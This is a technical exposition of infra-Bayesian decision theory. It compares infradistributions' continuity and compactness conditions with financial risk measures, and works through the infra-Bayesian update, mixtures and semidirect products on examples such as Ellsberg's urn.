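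As long as payoffs stay between 0 and 1, the values of sure amounts don't distinguish a non-crisp belief from a crisp one. In Kosoy's example h(c) = min(3c, c), which equals c for every c ≥ 0. But the payoff (0, 0.5) is worth 0, and adding a sure 0.5 makes it (0.5, 1), which is worth 1 instead of the 0.5 that C-additivity requires. So the rule h(c) = c on that range is much weaker than C-additivity. If negative payoffs are allowed, sure amounts do show the difference, since a sure loss of 1 is worth −3.

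Intermediate stakes also occur with other infradistributions, but they depend on wealth differently in each class. In Kosoy's example the infradistribution is homogeneous, so the best stake is always half the agent's wealth. If the agent is instead confident that outcome 1 has probability 0.6 but values payoffs with the entropic formula, with γ = 1, its best stake is ½ log 1.5, or about 0.203, at any wealth that can cover it. Wealth doesn't change this stake because a C-additive functional adds existing wealth to the value of the bet. With the cohomogeneous value P(min(f, 1)) and the same probability, an agent with wealth 0.8 stakes 0.2, just enough to reach 1 if it wins, and the bet has value 0.84. For the same reason, an agent with wealth 0.9 stakes 0.1.

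## Continuity and compactness conditions compared

With finitely many outcomes, the duality theorem needs no continuity assumption, because a concave function of n numbers is always continuous. With infinitely many outcomes, however, a functional can have all four properties of a lower expectation without corresponding to any set of ordinary probability distributions.

Let the outcomes be the natural numbers, so that a payoff is a bounded sequence f(0), f(1), …, and define

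L(f) = lim inf of f(n)

For a payoff f on the natural numbers, let L(f) be the limit inferior of the sequence f(0), f(1), f(2), …, which is the lowest level that the sequence keeps approaching. A payoff that alternates between 3 and 5 has value 3, and changing finitely many entries never changes the value. L is monotone, constant-preserving, superadditive and positively homogeneous, but no *countably additive* distribution P satisfies P(f) ≥ L(f) for every payoff f. The payoff that loses 1 on outcome k and is 0 elsewhere has L(f) = 0, so such a P would have to give k probability 0. This would hold for every k. Since countably additive probabilities add up over an infinite sequence of disjoint events, the natural numbers together would then have probability 0 instead of 1.

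The separation argument still produces a P, but one that is only *finitely additive*. One example uses a *nonprincipal ultrafilter*, a collection of sets of numbers that contains exactly one of each set and its complement, contains no finite set, and contains the intersection of any two of its members. P gives probability 1 to the sets in the collection and 0 to all others. Two disjoint sets can't both be in the collection, because their intersection is empty, so the probability of the union of two disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. The set of all numbers has probability 1, even though each single number has probability 0.

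As a capital requirement, −L would be absurd, because a position that loses a million dollars on each of the first billion outcomes would need no capital.

### A reference measure and the Fatou property

In finance, the usual remedy starts with a reference measure P. Two payoffs count as the same if they differ only on an event of P-probability 0. P doesn't have to be accurate, but it fixes which events are impossible. A risk measure ρ has the *Fatou property* if, whenever payoffs fₙ with a common bound converge to f with P-probability 1,

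ρ(f) ≤ lim inf ρ(fₙ)

A risk measure has the Fatou property if the capital requirement can't jump up in the limit when a bounded sequence of positions converges. Delbaen proved that a coherent risk measure can be represented by countably additive distributions exactly when it has this property, and the same holds for convex risk measures.

One direction follows from the penalty formula. For each Q in the formula, ρ(fₙ) ≥ Q(−fₙ) − α(Q). As n grows, Q(−fₙ) tends to Q(−f), because Q is countably additive and the payoffs have a common bound. So the lim inf of ρ(fₙ) is at least Q(−f) − α(Q) for every Q, and therefore at least the supremum of these values, which is ρ(f).

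The functional −L is not continuous along decreasing sequences of payoffs. Let fₙ be the payoff that loses 1 on the outcomes 0 to n and breaks even on the outcomes above n. Under −L, each fₙ requires no capital, but as n grows the payoffs decrease pointwise to a sure loss of 1, which requires capital of 1.

The *Lebesgue property* is stronger and requires ρ(fₙ) to converge to ρ(f). For convex risk measures it is equivalent to *continuity from below*, which means that ρ(fₙ) falls to ρ(f) whenever the payoffs fₙ rise to f. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2006) showed in *Law invariant risk measures have the Fatou property* that a convex risk measure with the Fatou property has the Lebesgue property exactly when, for every c, the distributions with α(Q) ≤ c form a weakly compact set. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any event with P-probability below δ has probability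 below ε under all of those distributions.

Expected shortfall at level α passes, since Q(A) is at most P(A)/α. The entropic risk measure passes too. Merging outcomes never raises relative entropy, so we can reduce the problem to whether an event A happens. With p = P(A) and q = Q(A), a penalty of at most c gives

c ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≥ q log(1/p) − log 2

Hence q ≤ (c + log 2)/log(1/p), which tends to 0 as p tends to 0. If c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, then q is at most 0.123.

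### Compact almost-support

Kosoy and Appel use no reference measure. They considered allowing every bounded measurable payoff, but the dual objects would then have included finitely additive measures, which most textbook results don't cover. They chose bounded continuous payoffs instead. Every payoff on the natural numbers is continuous, so this choice doesn't exclude L, and they added a compactness condition to exclude it.

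A set is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. On the real line, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones, and among the natural numbers, they are the finite ones. A functional h has *compact almost-support* if for every ε > 0 there is a compact set K such that, for all payoffs f and f′ that agree on K,

|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε × (the largest difference between f and f′)

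Together with the Lipschitz bound, this condition is equivalent to requiring that the measure parts of all the a-measures in H lie in one compact set of measures. By Prokhorov's theorem, these measures have bounded total mass and are tight, so for every ε > 0 there is a single compact set K such that each measure has mass at most ε outside K.

Suppose the measures are tight, so that each assigns mass at most ε outside a compact set K. If f and f′ agree on K, then for every a-measure (m, b) in H, m(f) and m(f′) differ by at most ε times the largest difference between f and f′. The infimums over H therefore differ by at most that much.

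For the converse, suppose that h has compact almost-support, and take any (m, b) in H. Let g be a continuous payoff between 0 and 1 that is zero on K. For every t > 0,

−t m(g) + b ≥ h(−tg) ≥ −εt

so m(g) ≤ ε + b/t. Letting t grow gives m(g) ≤ ε. Payoffs such as g can come as close as we like to the payoff that is 1 everywhere outside K, so m has mass at most ε there.

The constant b disappeared because t could be arbitrarily large. A distribution with a penalty of a million must satisfy the same bound as one with no penalty, whereas the Lebesgue property restricts the distributions separately at each penalty level.

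The published proof of the duality theorem has a gap at this point. *LBIT Proofs 1* assumes that every continuous linear functional on bounded continuous payoffs is a finite signed measure. This is true when the outcome space is compact, but on the natural numbers the ultrafilter gives a functional that is not. The converse argument above closes the gap because it never uses countable additivity. It shows that any finitely additive m to which it applies is almost concentrated on compact sets, and is therefore countably additive.

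### Three test cases

The worst case over all natural numbers, h(f) = inf f(n), is a coherent lower expectation whose credal set contains every distribution on the natural numbers. It has no compact almost-support, because for any finite set K, a payoff of 0 on K and −1 outside K has value −1, although it agrees on K with the zero payoff. Terán's counterexample to the Monte Carlo formula used the corresponding upper expectation.

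The lower expectation has the Fatou property under a reference measure that gives every number positive probability, but it lacks the Lebesgue property. The payoffs that are 1 up to n and 0 above n increase to the constant 1 as n grows, yet each has lower expectation 0. A payoff may also have no worst distribution. For example, the payoff 1/(k + 1) at each number k has lower expectation 0, but every distribution gives it a positive expected value.

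Complete ignorance is allowed on a compact space, because the whole space can serve as K. The space of infinite strings of bits is compact, so Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no restriction on the odd ones, is an infradistribution.

Let P be the standard normal distribution on the real line, and let h be the entropic value h(f) = −log P(e^(−f)). Its penalty, the relative entropy with respect to P, has compact level sets, so h satisfies the finance condition. But the normal distribution with mean n and variance 1 has penalty n²/2, which is finite for every n, so all these distributions belong to H. No bounded interval holds most of the probability under all of them, so h fails the 2020 condition.

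The failure also shows in the values. Suppose a position loses t outside the interval from −5 to 5 and breaks even inside it, except on a narrow ramp that keeps the payoff continuous. The probability of an outcome outside the interval is about 0.0000006.

| Size of loss t | Capital required | Capital per unit of t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 5.63 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 85.6 | 0.86 |
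| 1,000 | 985.6 | 0.99 |

Compact almost-support would require some interval for which the last column stays below ε for all t, but with a wider interval the column still rises, only at larger t. The condition fails in the same way for any P that doesn't put all its probability on one compact set, because for every compact K, conditioning P on the outside of K gives a distribution with the finite penalty log(1/P(outside K)). So under the 2020 definition, the entropic value is an infradistribution only if P has compact support.

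**G-expectation.** On bounded continuous payoffs of the path up to a fixed date, the lower expectation −Ê[−f] is a crisp infradistribution. Denis, Hu and Peng represent G-expectation using a tight set of distributions, each with total mass 1, so the lower expectation has compact almost-support. The compact sets can consist of paths that start at 0 and satisfy |B_t − B_s| ≤ C|t − s|^(1/5) for all dates s and t. The uniform bound on the expected fourth powers of the path's changes lets us make the probability of leaving this set as small as we like by choosing C large enough.

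No single reference measure covers all these volatilities, so the Fatou and Lebesgue properties, as defined for one P, don't apply. But an infradistribution is defined only on continuous payoffs. It can value the sum of squared changes over any finite number of periods, if we cap the sum to keep it bounded, but it can't directly value the limit of these sums, which determines the volatility, because the limit is not a continuous function of the path.

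### Later work relaxes the condition

Appel later replaced compact almost-support with a weaker condition, in which K may depend on the size of the payoffs. For every ε and B there must be a compact K such that |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε whenever f and f′ agree on K and stay between −B and B. For monotone, concave, 1-Lipschitz functionals with h(0) ≥ 0, Appel proved that this condition is equivalent to having a set of a-measures in which, for each c, the minimal points with b ≤ c have measure parts in a compact set. The latter property is close to the condition on the level sets of the penalty in finance.

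The normal example now satisfies the condition. If f and f′ stay between −B and B and agree on K, their entropic values differ by at most e^(2B) × P(outside K). To keep this bound below 0.01, K must extend about 3.2 standard deviations on each side when B = 1, and about 6.7 when B = 10. Distant distributions no longer matter because, if f lies between −B and B, its worst distribution has a penalty of at most 2B. For the normal distributions with mean n, this means n is at most 2 when B = 1 and 20 when B = 100.

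On a Polish space with a reference measure P, the Lebesgue property implies the relaxed condition for 1-Lipschitz functionals. P has almost all its probability on some compact K, and any event unlikely enough under P is also unlikely under every Q with a penalty of at most c. The converse fails. Let h be the worst case over the interval from 0 to 1, with the uniform distribution as the reference measure. The payoffs min(nx, 1) rise to 1 except at x = 0, an outcome of probability 0, so they count as converging to a sure 1. Their worst case remains 0, which violates the Lebesgue property. The example does not violate the infra-Bayesian condition, because the payoffs do not converge to 1 at x = 0.

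| Functional | Fatou | Lebesgue | Compact almost-support, 2020 | Relaxed condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lim inf over the natural numbers | No | No | No | No |
| Worst case over the natural numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Worst case over [0, 1] | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic value, normal P | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected shortfall, normal P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G-expectation, continuous payoffs | No single P | No single P | Yes | Yes |

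Expected shortfall satisfies even the 2020 condition because every distribution in its credal set has a penalty of 0. For positively homogeneous functionals, the two infra-Bayesian conditions are equivalent, since scaling down a large payoff scales down its value by the same factor.

Representing h by a set of a-measures requires a condition weaker than compactness. If continuous payoffs fₙ decrease pointwise to a continuous payoff f, then h(fₙ) must decrease to h(f). The worst case over the natural numbers satisfies this condition, but the lim inf does not. The payoffs that are 0 up to n and 1 above n decrease pointwise to 0, and each still has lim inf 1. Appel used this example to show why the duality theorem needs a continuity condition.

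Nendel (2022), in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$*, proved a finance version for bounded continuous payoffs on a Polish space. A convex monotone functional can be represented by countably additive measures exactly when it is continuous from below. This is the same requirement with the sign reversed, because these functionals value losses. The *mixed topology* is the one that Appel calls the strict topology. A sequence of payoffs converges in it if the payoffs have a common bound and converge uniformly on every compact set. Appel showed that the relaxed condition is equivalent to continuity in this topology. Nendel also proved that a convex monotone functional is continuous in it if it is continuous on each set of payoffs with a common bound. The common bound plays the role that B has in the relaxed condition.

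Appel's later definition also changed the normalization. It requires h(0) ≥ 0 but no longer requires h(1) = 1, so the functional with an uncertain discount factor between 0.9 and 1 qualifies without rescaling. But it limits the Lipschitz constant to 1, which excludes Kosoy's betting example min(3x, y).

### From payoffs in [0, 1] to all bounded payoffs

The first 2020 definition of infradistributions covered only payoffs between 0 and 1. It needed no compactness condition to rule out finitely additive measures, because the outcome space was compact. However, its sets contained pairs with negative parts, called *sa-measures*. Changing the definition to cover all bounded payoffs removed these pairs.

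The change also made minimal points easy to find, since one only has to lower b, and it improved how beliefs combine. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and we combine the belief that A has probability at least 1/2 with the belief that B does. Only the distribution (1/2, 1/2, 0) satisfies both, so the payoff (1, 1, 0) should be worth 1. However, if payoffs cannot exceed 1, the combined belief values it at only 1/2, because both sets contain the a-measure with weight 1/2 on C and constant 1/2. This a-measure gives a payoff f the value 1/2 + f(C)/2. The first belief gives f the value f(A)/2 plus half of f's smallest value, which is at most 1/2 + f(C)/2, and the same bound holds for the second belief.

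Once payoffs can exceed 1, the payoff (10, 0, 0) excludes this a-measure, because that payoff is worth 5 under the first belief but only 1/2 under the a-measure. The combination then gives (1, 1, 0) its full value of 1. Appel spent a month trying to make such operations work well with payoffs between 0 and 1 before giving up. The larger payoff space also let Kosoy and Appel treat the set of infradistributions on a Polish space as a Polish space itself, and describe well-behaved maps into it largely in terms of continuity.

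The drawback is that the functional now contains information that an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 never uses. P(f) and P(min(f, 1)) agree on every payoff in that range, but the first values a sure 2 at 2 and the second values it at 1. Extending a belief from the smaller range also causes a problem, because the result can depend on whether we extend before or after taking a Knightian mixture. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the earlier functional min(2P(f), P(f)/2 + 1/2) is never below P(f), so a Knightian mixture of the two is just P(f), and the largest extension of that mixture values a sure loss of 1 at −1. If we extend the two functionals first and then take the smaller value, the same loss is worth −2.

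The change also created the problem with the normal distribution. When payoffs f lie between 0 and 1, the entropic value weights each outcome by its probability under P times e^(−f)/P(e^(−f)), a factor of at most e. Changing a payoff outside K therefore changes the value by at most e × P(outside K) times the size of the change, so the entropic value satisfies even the 2020 form of compact almost-support.

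## The infra-Bayesian update and product compared with earlier rules, 2020 to 2022

In Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, an agent that sticks to its plan after learning that the drawn ball is not yellow ranks bets in a way that no credal set on red and black can represent. An infradistribution can represent this ranking because it can attach a constant to each measure. Kosoy and Appel based their 2020 update rule on this fact.

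### The update on payoffs

Suppose an agent with the infradistribution h learns that the event E happened. Only payoffs on E are still open, but h values payoffs on all the outcomes. So the agent fills in the rest with its off-event payoff g and computes

F(f) = h(f on E, g off E)

F is monotone, concave and Lipschitz because h is, but F(0) need not be 0 and F(1) need not be 1. Subtracting F(0) and dividing by the gap between F(1) and F(0) repairs this:

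h_E(f) = [F(f) − F(0)] / [F(1) − F(0)]

Normalizing doesn't change the ranking, so after updating on E the agent ranks payoffs the way it previously ranked their completed versions, which equal g outside E. The agent keeps to its plan if g is the plan's payoff outside E.

If h is the expected value under a single distribution P, then F(f) is the expected payoff from f on E plus the expected payoff from g off E. The second part is the same for every f, so it cancels. The gap is P(E), so the formula becomes Bayes' rule. With several distributions, g doesn't cancel, because it affects which distribution is worst.

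Kosoy and Appel call the gap the probability of E relative to g, although they think it is better understood as how much the agent cares about what happens in E. For a crisp h, the gap is the lowest probability that the credal set gives E when g = 0, and the highest when g = 1. If the gap is zero, the update is undefined, just as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero. If someone learns that the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black, the gap is zero for g = 0, because the urn may contain no black balls, and 2/3 for g = 1.

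When the agent's policy affects the probability of E, the update must use the same scale for every policy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards, and his predictions are 99% accurate. The traveller's utility is 0 for dying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. With g = 0 for death, F after the rescue is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 for paying and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for not paying, so the traveller pays. Rescaling each policy by its own probability of rescue would give 0.4 and 0.5, and the traveller would refuse to pay.

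An infradistribution assigns values only to continuous payoffs, so the payoff that equals f on E and g off E must be continuous. This condition holds when E is a finite history of discrete observations. For noisy evidence, Kosoy and Appel use a continuous function L(x), the probability of the observation when the outcome is x, and evaluate the payoff L(x)f(x) + (1 − L(x))g(x). They derive this from the rule for events by adding a coordinate that records whether the observation occurred.

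For example, suppose a state is 1 with probability p in [0.3, 0.6] and a sensor reports the state correctly 80% of the time. After the sensor reports 1, a bet that pays 1 if the state is 1 is worth 0.63 with g = 0 and 0.75 with g = 1. Prior-by-prior updating gives 0.63, and maximum likelihood gives 0.86.

### The update on a-measures

An a-measure (m, b) gives the completed payoff a value with three parts: the value of f on E under m, the value of g off E under m, and b. The last two don't depend on f, so together they form the new constant. The update therefore works as follows:

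1. Delete the part of m that lies outside E.
2. Add to b the value that g had on the deleted part.
3. Subtract F(0) from the constant.
4. Divide the measure and the constant by the gap.

Closing the resulting set and adding all larger constants gives the set form of h_E.

In the urn, the distribution with probability p of black becomes a measure with weight 1/3 on red and p on black, plus the constant (2/3 − p)g. Let r be the payoff on red and s the payoff on black. The worst p is 2/3 if s is below g and 0 if s is above it, so

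F(r, s) = r/3 + (2/3) × min(s, g)

Normalizing gives h_E(r, s) = r + 2 min(s, 0) for g = 0 and h_E(r, s) = r/3 + (2/3) min(s, 1) for g = 1. The table also includes g = 1/2 and the hedge that pays 0.6 on either colour.

| Payoff on (red, black) | g = 0 | g = 1/2 | g = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Black (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Hedge (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

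Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column. The agent bets on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1, as it planned in both cases. If yellow pays 1/2, it chooses the hedge. It had planned this too, because before the news the hedge was worth 0.533 and each bet was worth 1/3.

Let δ_R and δ_B be the distributions that make red and black certain. The following a-measures generate the updated sets:

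- For g = 0: (δ_R, 0) and (δ_R + 2δ_B, 0), with masses 1 and 3.
- For g = 1/2: (½δ_R, 1/2) and (½δ_R + δ_B, 0), with masses 1/2 and 3/2.
- For g = 1: (⅓δ_R, 2/3) and (⅓δ_R + ⅔δ_B, 0), with masses 1/3 and 1.

### Why a crisp belief stops being crisp

The initial belief about the urn was a credal set, but none of the three updated beliefs is one. Before the update, a gain of 1 paid only if the ball was not yellow was worth 1/3, the lowest probability of that event. A loss of 1 on the same condition was worth −1, because the event might be certain. With g = 0, the update divides both values by 1/3, so a sure gain of 1 is now worth 1 and a sure loss of 1 is worth −3. This updated belief is homogeneous but not cash-invariant, so its negative is neither a coherent nor a convex risk measure.

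With g = 1, a certain payoff of 1 has value 1, but a certain payoff of 4 has value only 2. The updated belief is cohomogeneous because every generating a-measure has λ + b = 1. The same holds for every crisp h when g = 1. Restricting a distribution to E moves the mass outside E into the constant term b, so λ + b is still 1. The update then subtracts F(0) from b and divides both terms by 1 − F(0), so their sum is again 1.

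Expected-utility preferences are still expected-utility preferences after Bayesian updating, a property that *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* calls closure. Credal sets don't have this property under the infra-Bayesian rule, but infradistributions do whenever the gap is positive. Hanany and Klibanoff kept credal sets, but their rules ensure only that the act the agent chose stays optimal. The infra-Bayesian rule preserves the ranking of all payoffs on E and requires knowing only g.

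### What happens to unlikely distributions

For a crisp belief and g = 1, let M be the highest probability that any distribution in the credal set gives E. The update replaces each distribution P with its conditional distribution given E, scaled to mass P(E)/M, and adds the constant 1 − P(E)/M. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the constant makes a distribution that gave E a low probability less likely to determine the worst case. Maximum likelihood updating would remove that distribution.

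With g = 0, each distribution's mass is P(E) divided by the lowest probability of E, and there is no constant. The distributions that made E least likely have the smallest masses, so they tend to determine the worst case for positive payoffs. Kosoy and Appel therefore recommend g = 1 over g = 0 for an agent that doesn't care what happens off the event. In the urn with g = 0, red is worth 1 after "not yellow" because the worst distribution has no black balls, even though that distribution made "not yellow" as unlikely as possible.

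The difference from the older rules shows up in the earlier urn of black and white balls, drawn with replacement, where the proportion q of black can be anything from 0 to 1. After n black balls in a row, with g = 1, a bet on black for the next draw is worth

min over q of [qⁿ × q + (1 − qⁿ)]

| Black balls in a row | Prior-by-prior | Maximum likelihood | Infra-Bayesian, g = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
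| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.9996 |

The infra-Bayesian value rises gradually because a small q, which would make the bet bad, also makes a run of black balls unlikely. With g = 0 the update is undefined, since the credal set includes q = 0.

This example also shows a limit to the link between the best prize and maximum likelihood. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines Bayesian rules for non-additive probabilities and maximum-likelihood rules for sets of priors. The two kinds of rule coincide for agents that can be described in both ways. Ellsberg's urn fits both descriptions, so for payoffs up to 1 the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1 matches maximum likelihood exactly. The credal set for repeated draws does not fit both, and there the infra-Bayesian update differs from maximum likelihood.

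### Who found the rule first

Kosoy and Appel presented their update as new in 2020, but Kosoy later wrote that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already contained the correct rule. That paper expresses beliefs as orderings of actions instead of a-measures or functionals. Kosoy called the two results equivalent, though she thought her version had some advantages, and said the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning.

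For a given g, the two rules are equivalent because both rank payoffs by h(f on E, g off E). However, Pires describes each of the 1993 rules as using one common g, while Kosoy and Appel take g from the agent's policy. Hanany and Klibanoff claimed that their rules were the first, for any model of preferences over acts, to reconcile typical Ellsberg choices with dynamic consistency for all non-null events. Completing the payoff and using the agent's own plan to ensure consistency are therefore both older than infra-Bayesianism.

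The 2020 version adds an explicit description of the updated belief and a rule that can be applied to its own output. Learning E and then E′, with the same g throughout, gives the same result as learning both at once. The second update evaluates a payoff that is f where both events happen and g everywhere else, and its normalization removes the constants left by the first. For example, if g = 1 and the agent learns "not yellow" and then "not red", the first update gives r/3 + (2/3) min(s, 1). Setting r = 1 and normalizing gives min(s, 1), the same result as learning "black" directly.

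The values of h_E contain more information than the ranking does. Suppose E has probability 1/2 and the agent uses the entropic value with γ = 1 and g = 0. Its ranking after E is the same as under the entropic value with the conditional distribution, because both depend only on the conditional expected value of e^(−f). But h_E gives a sure 10 the value 1.82, while a conditional risk measure in finance would give it the value 10. The finance rule values every sure amount at itself, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule requires this only for 0 and 1. This choice of scale makes it easy to combine hypotheses.

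### Mixtures of hypotheses

Suppose the agent has several hypotheses h₁, h₂, … with prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, …, and values a payoff at the weighted average of their values. Write Gᵢ for the gap of hypothesis i, computed with the shared g. Kosoy and Appel's theorem is

h_E(f) = Σ ζᵢ Gᵢ hᵢ,E(f) / Σ ζᵢ Gᵢ

where hᵢ,E is hypothesis i after its own update. The proof takes one line. Each hypothesis has Fᵢ(f) = Fᵢ(0) + Gᵢ hᵢ,E(f), and averaging these, subtracting the average of the Fᵢ(0) and dividing by the average gap gives the formula. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, Gᵢ is the probability that it gave E, and the theorem is Bayes' rule for a prior over hypotheses.

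In general the new weights depend on g. Suppose two hypotheses, Ellsberg's urn and an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour, each have weight 1/2. For "not yellow", the known urn has a gap of 2/3 whatever g is. If yellow was going to pay nothing (g = 0), Ellsberg's urn has a gap of 1/3, so the observation lowers its weight to 1/3, and red is then worth 2/3 and black 1/3. If yellow was going to pay 1 (g = 1), Ellsberg's urn has a gap of 1, so the observation raises its weight to 3/5, and red is then worth 2/5 and black 3/5.

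The weights therefore measure how much the agent's choice matters under each hypothesis, and are not posterior probabilities in the usual sense. A hypothesis with a gap of zero gets no weight in the mixture, so the agent chooses by the others. Otherwise, one hypothesis under which the choice makes no difference could spoil the whole calculation.

The formula fails if the hypotheses form a Knightian mixture, in which the agent takes the smallest of their values. The update is then

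h_E(f) = {minᵢ [Fᵢ(0) + Gᵢ hᵢ,E(f)] − minᵢ Fᵢ(0)} / {minᵢ [Fᵢ(0) + Gᵢ] − minᵢ Fᵢ(0)}

The constants Fᵢ(0) no longer cancel, because the worst hypothesis may differ between payoffs. Ellsberg's urn is a Knightian mixture of ordinary distributions, one for each p, so its updated belief needs constants when g isn't zero.

### Products

An update breaks a belief up by what the agent learns. A *semidirect product* goes the other way and builds a belief about two stages from a belief h about the first stage and a *kernel* K, which assigns to each first-stage outcome x an infradistribution K(x) over the second stage. The value of a payoff f(x, y) is

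(h ⋉ K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)))

The calculation starts with the second stage, where K(x) assigns a value to the remaining payoff for each x. Then h assigns a value to the resulting function of x. Kosoy and Appel require K(x)(f) to vary continuously with x and the Lipschitz constants to have a common bound.

When h and all the K(x) are C-additive, this formula is the recursion for time-consistent risk measures, ρ₀(f) = ρ₀(−ρ₁(f)), with ρ₁ = −K(x). If K(x) is the same for every x, the formula is Peng's independence with the sign reversed, and the order of the two stages matters. The formula reduces to ordinary independence when both beliefs are single distributions.

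For any a-measure (m, b) in h and any choice of a-measures (mₓ, bₓ) in K(x), one for each x, the product contains the joint measure defined by m and the mₓ, with constant b plus the integral of bₓ under m. When all the masses are 1, the constants combine like penalties in dynamic risk measures, where the total penalty is today's penalty plus the expected penalty tomorrow. For crisp beliefs the constants are zero, and choosing a distribution for each x gives a rectangular set.

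Kosoy and Appel also define a *free product*, which specifies a belief about each stage but not how the stages depend on each other. For two fair coins, the semidirect product with a constant kernel gives two heads probability 1/4. The free product contains every joint distribution in which each coin is fair, so the probability of two heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Unlike the semidirect product, the free product doesn't depend on the order of the stages.

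### Recovering the first stage

In ordinary probability, ignoring the second coordinate of a joint distribution gives back the distribution of the first. The semidirect product of an infradistribution h and a kernel K has this property for every h only if K is C-additive. A payoff that depends only on x is a constant c at the second stage, so K must satisfy K(x)(c) = c for all c. For infradistributions on bounded payoffs, this is the same as C-additivity.

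The updated urn with g = 0 shows the distortion. Let the first stage be a fair coin, and let K(x) be r + 2 min(s, 0) whichever side comes up. A payoff of 1 on heads and −1 on tails depends only on the coin, so its value should be 0. But K assigns 1 to a sure payoff of 1 and −3 to a sure payoff of −1, so the product assigns −1 to the bet. The updated urn with g = 1 avoids this problem for payoffs up to 1, because it assigns every sure payoff up to 1 its correct value.

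The problem grows with the number of stages. With g = 0, each added stage triples the value of a sure loss, so a loss of 1 is valued at −59,049 after ten stages. Kosoy and Appel extend the product to infinitely many stages for C-additive kernels. They say this condition is sufficient but that they don't know whether it is necessary.

Even with arbitrary kernels, some beliefs are not semidirect products. Suppose the first stage of Ellsberg's urn reveals whether the ball is yellow, and the second reveals its colour if it isn't. In any semidirect product, the ranking of bets on red and black at the second stage depends only on K("not yellow"). But in the urn, a bet on red is worth more than a bet on black when yellow pays 0, and less when yellow pays 1, so no kernel can reproduce this belief. In ordinary probability, the disintegration theorem says that every joint distribution on well-behaved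 spaces splits into a first-stage distribution and a kernel.

Kosoy and Appel proved a weaker version, in which updating a semidirect product gives another semidirect product. For each x, the new kernel is K(x) updated on the part of the observation that concerns x, with the corresponding part of g. Let G(x) be the gap in that update and c(x) the value of F(0) in it. The value of a payoff f under the new first-stage belief is found by applying h to G(x)f(x) + c(x) and normalizing. For ordinary probabilities, G(x) is the likelihood of the observation given x, and the new first-stage belief is the usual posterior over x.

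## What a set of distributions promises and how it is learned, 2020 to 2026

A reader summarizing Kosoy and Appel's 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism doubted that an infradistribution could represent both a belief and an aversion to risk. A belief is supposed to reflect the world, but by duality any well-behaved concave functional is an infradistribution, and concave functionals can represent almost any aversion to risk.

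The reader's example was an infinite string of bits. The even bits come from a fair coin. The odd bits come from another agent, whom we can't model but suspect of choosing 1 slightly more often than 0. A risk-averse gambler would bet a little on 1, while someone with no reliable probability for the odd bits would not bet at all. Kosoy replied that infradistributions can recommend small bets, citing the two-outcome bet in which the best stake was half the agent's wealth. The reader objected that Kosoy had only found a set that rationalizes the behaviour, when some fact about reality should determine the set.

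### One functional, two agents

The worry is justified, because expected shortfall under a known distribution and worst-case reasoning over a credal set can be the same functional. Suppose one agent knows that a coin shows 1 with probability 6/13, about 0.46, and values a payoff by its average over the worst 10/13 of cases, which is the negative of expected shortfall at that level. A second agent knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6 on each toss, and values a payoff by its lower expectation.

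The dual formula for expected shortfall caps the probability of outcome 1 at (6/13)/(10/13) = 0.6 and that of outcome 0 at (7/13)/(10/13) = 0.7. So the first agent's credal set is also the interval [0.3, 0.6], and the two agents agree on the value of every payoff. For example, both value the payoff (0, 10) at 3.

Their values can differ over many tosses. If the payoff is the average result of 100 tosses, the first agent values it at about 0.44, because the average is very likely to be close to 0.46. The second agent values it at 0.3. But if the first agent applies expected shortfall one toss at a time, as some time-consistent risk measures do, it also values the payoff at 0.3, and no choice between payoffs distinguishes the agents. They still disagree about the coin, since a long run of tosses that averages 0.35 would prove the first agent wrong but not the second.

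Another reply in the discussion pointed out that duality lets us interpret all risk aversion as radical uncertainty about part of the environment, combined with an assumption of the worst. Here, though, that interpretation gets the first agent's beliefs wrong. Kosoy has used both interpretations. Her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), describes the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution as a mathematical representation of risk aversion towards unquantifiable uncertainty, and elsewhere as a metaphor for features of the world that are too hard to model.

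### Guarantees that depend on the truth

Kosoy answered the reader by describing what the agent is guaranteed to get. A crisp infradistribution is a claim that the true distribution lies in the set. If the claim is true, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation of its choice; otherwise the agent has no guarantee. For other infradistributions, the lower bound varies with the true distribution. Kosoy compared them to fuzzy sets, whose members belong to different degrees, and said that these degrees are formally defined for the homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive classes.

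The bounds follow from the duality formula. Suppose the agent chooses a payoff f with value v = h(f), the true distribution is μ, and the infradistribution contains the a-measure (λμ, b). Then λμ(f) + b is at least v, so

μ(f) ≥ (v − b)/λ

| Class | Minimal points | Least expected payoff if μ is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisp | λ = 1, b = 0 | v |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | v − b |
| Homogeneous | b = 0, λ ≥ 1 | v/λ |
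| Cohomogeneous | b = 1 − λ | 1 − (1 − v)/λ |

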